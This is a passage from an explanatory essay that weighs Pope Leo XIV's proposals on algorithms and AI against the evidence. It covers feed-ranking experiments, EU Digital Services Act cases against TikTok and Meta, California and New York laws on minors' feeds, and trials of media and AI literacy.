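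Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the designs that added news and challenged stereotypes. Promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic ones did not make people's experience measurably worse, so it's probably the best candidate for a company willing to have users spend a little less time on its platform.

For a regulator, an effect too small for any one user to notice could still matter across a whole country, especially since a platform can keep a new ranking running for years. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would have less reason to write outrageous posts. That is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

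The evidence is too weak to justify forcing every platform to adopt a particular ranking, which might do little good and leave users less satisfied. It better supports requiring platforms to test alternative rankings and publish the effects on hostility as well as engagement. Companies run such tests all the time, but outsiders now have to build browser extensions to do the same.

### What European law requires

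The European Union's Digital Services Act, Regulation 2022/2065, already requires some of the openness Leo wants. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend content. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each feed that does not depend on profiling the user.

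Neither article stops a platform from making its engagement-based feed the default. Most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the algorithmic feed, even though they could have switched.

The stronger rules, in Articles 34 and 35, require the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 34 lists harm to civic discourse and to mental health among those risks. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, could therefore try to bring a case about polarization, but its main findings on feeds in 2026 concerned users' well-being.

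According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), the European Commission found in February that TikTok's design could push people into "autopilot mode" by rewarding them with an endless supply of new videos. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar conclusion about Facebook and Instagram and said Meta had to change key features or face a fine, according to NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026).

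The finding closest to Leo's complaint came on 6 November. The European Commission objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to find (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok says the findings misrepresent how its platform works.

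These three findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides. A fine can reach 6% of a company's yearly turnover, which could be enough to persuade it to accept slightly less viewing time. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion.

The proposed changes might not reduce polarization, however. A TikTok feed that followed explicit preferences could show users less outrage but more posts they agree with, as did the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences. That trade-off may be good for a teenager who keeps seeing videos about self-harm, but worse for a voter.

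Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the EU should follow these cases with clear, binding rules for all platforms. Individual cases are slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation more than two years before the November finding.

### American laws on children's feeds

State laws restricting feeds in the US have mostly applied to minors. California's SB 976 stops platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also switches personalization off by default and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. From 2027, platforms will have to assess whether users are minors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

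The main objection in court is that choosing which posts to show is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled on a challenge from NetChoice, a trade association that includes Google, Meta and X (Judge Nelson, 2025, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). The court let the feed rules take effect but blocked a rule that would have let parents hide like counts in their children's feeds, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*.

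Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases. On 5 August 2026 federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that a platform's decisions about what to remove are protected expression. Davila held that personalized ranking is different because it only predicts what will keep someone scrolling. He wrote that a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

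The technology doesn't fit that distinction neatly. A platform's staff choose how much each reaction counts, which is a judgment about what matters. Twitter's ranking in 2023 did not reflect users' preferences very faithfully either, since it favoured political tweets that users liked less than those in the chronological feed.

If higher courts adopt Davila's reasoning, states could restrict engagement-based feeds but might not be able to make companies replace them with bridging-based ones. Davila accepted that a company expresses a value when it bars posts about self-harm. A feed designed to promote compassion and demote outrage surely expresses one too, so the First Amendment would probably protect it.

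The companies have appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal, so they asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend it. MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026) reports that Meta told the Ninth Circuit it would otherwise have to "fundamentally transform its services". In October, California asked the court to uphold the restrictions.

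Some opponents are more concerned about teenagers than companies. In Mackey (2026), *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that the law violates young people's right to receive what others say. The argument has some merit. A teenager whose feed contains only accounts they already follow will find it harder to discover new ones, and one who needs information about a subject their parents disapprove of may not want to ask them for permission.

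Similar rules are due to take effect in New York on 25 January 2027. They restrict feeds that are based on a child's earlier likes and other reactions, and ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that adults will have to prove their age to keep their usual feeds. NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block the rules, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). It has also sued over a separate New York law requiring warning labels about addictive features, according to Mion (2026) in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*.

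According to Davila's order, California acted out of concern about children's sleep, depression and self-harm. Lawmakers did not design these rules to reduce polarization. The rules may protect children from some of the "quick emotions" Leo describes, but they leave most voters' feeds unchanged.

### Can schools teach people to judge what they see?

Leo XIV is much more specific about education. He wants people to learn how algorithms shape what they see in their feeds, how AI companies make money and how to check the sources an AI system gives them. He wants this education to reach older adults and people on the margins of society as well as schoolchildren.

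The best trials of media literacy measure whether people can tell true news from false. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports a trial of a short list of tips for spotting false news, modelled on a Facebook campaign. Guess also led the Facebook experiment on chronological feeds. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%, and some of the improvement remained several weeks later. Well-educated Indians improved by 17.5%, but the gain did not last, and people in a largely rural part of northern India did not improve. The tips also made people a little more suspicious of accurate headlines.

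Two trials in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that the amount of teaching matters. Sumitra Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021) tested an hour of training in people's homes during an election. The training did not help on average, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognizing false stories that suited their side. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Badrinathan and others, tested a four-month course for about 13,500 schoolchildren. The pupils became better at telling true information from false and were still better four months after the course, by which time their parents had improved too. The course was about health, but the pupils also became better at judging political stories.

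These results are encouraging for Leo's proposal. But being able to spot false stories doesn't protect anyone from a feed full of accurate but infuriating ones, and the trials did not test whether pupils became less hostile to people they disagreed with.

There is less evidence on AI literacy, and one experiment is discouraging. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that share, but it made students reject more of the correct suggestions.

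A general warning can make people more doubtful without helping them know what to doubt. Leo's advice to check AI's sources against something else is more useful because it gives people a way to act on their doubts. But checking takes time, and a student who uses a chatbot to save time may not bother. A longer course might change such habits, as the one in Bihar seems to have done for news.

### Banning AI from school

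The two largest American school districts have instead moved to restrict student use of generative AI. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

New York's version better fits the research on learning, because beginners seem to have the most to lose and younger pupils are beginners at nearly everything. Older students know more, which helps them judge an answer, and will soon use AI without a teacher nearby. But a ban also rules out helpful uses, such as the supervised tutoring that raised maths scores in Sierra Leone, and a school can't enforce it at home, where pupils do much of the work they might hand to a chatbot.

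A ban can be compatible with what Leo wants. A teacher can print out a chatbot's answer and ask the class to find the mistakes without letting pupils use the chatbot. But this exercise doesn't let them practise deciding for themselves when to use AI, and Leo's warning about evading the effort of thinking is largely about that decision.

### Does literacy put the burden on the wrong people?

One objection to literacy programs is that they ask users to protect themselves from products that companies could make safer. In the Commission's case against TikTok, for example, the company can point to its button for unwanted videos, but its algorithm still recommends more of whatever people watch. A student who has learned that the feed tracks her viewing time may still find it hard to stop watching.

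Leo asks platforms, developers and lawmakers to act as well as schools, and he puts their responsibility before education. But he tells schools what to teach, while he only "invites" AI developers to be transparent and lets platforms decide what the common good requires. A company could endorse the whole message without changing its feed. His May encyclical is more balanced because it also calls for strong laws.

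How responsibility should be shared also depends on the problem. Companies and regulators have to deal with feeds, because users can't change the ranking formula and the default feed will affect far more people than any lesson about it. Reliance on chatbots depends more on the user. A developer can train a model to admit ignorance and flatter less, and a school can keep AI out of the classroom for a few years, but neither can make an adult check an answer or write a first draft alone.
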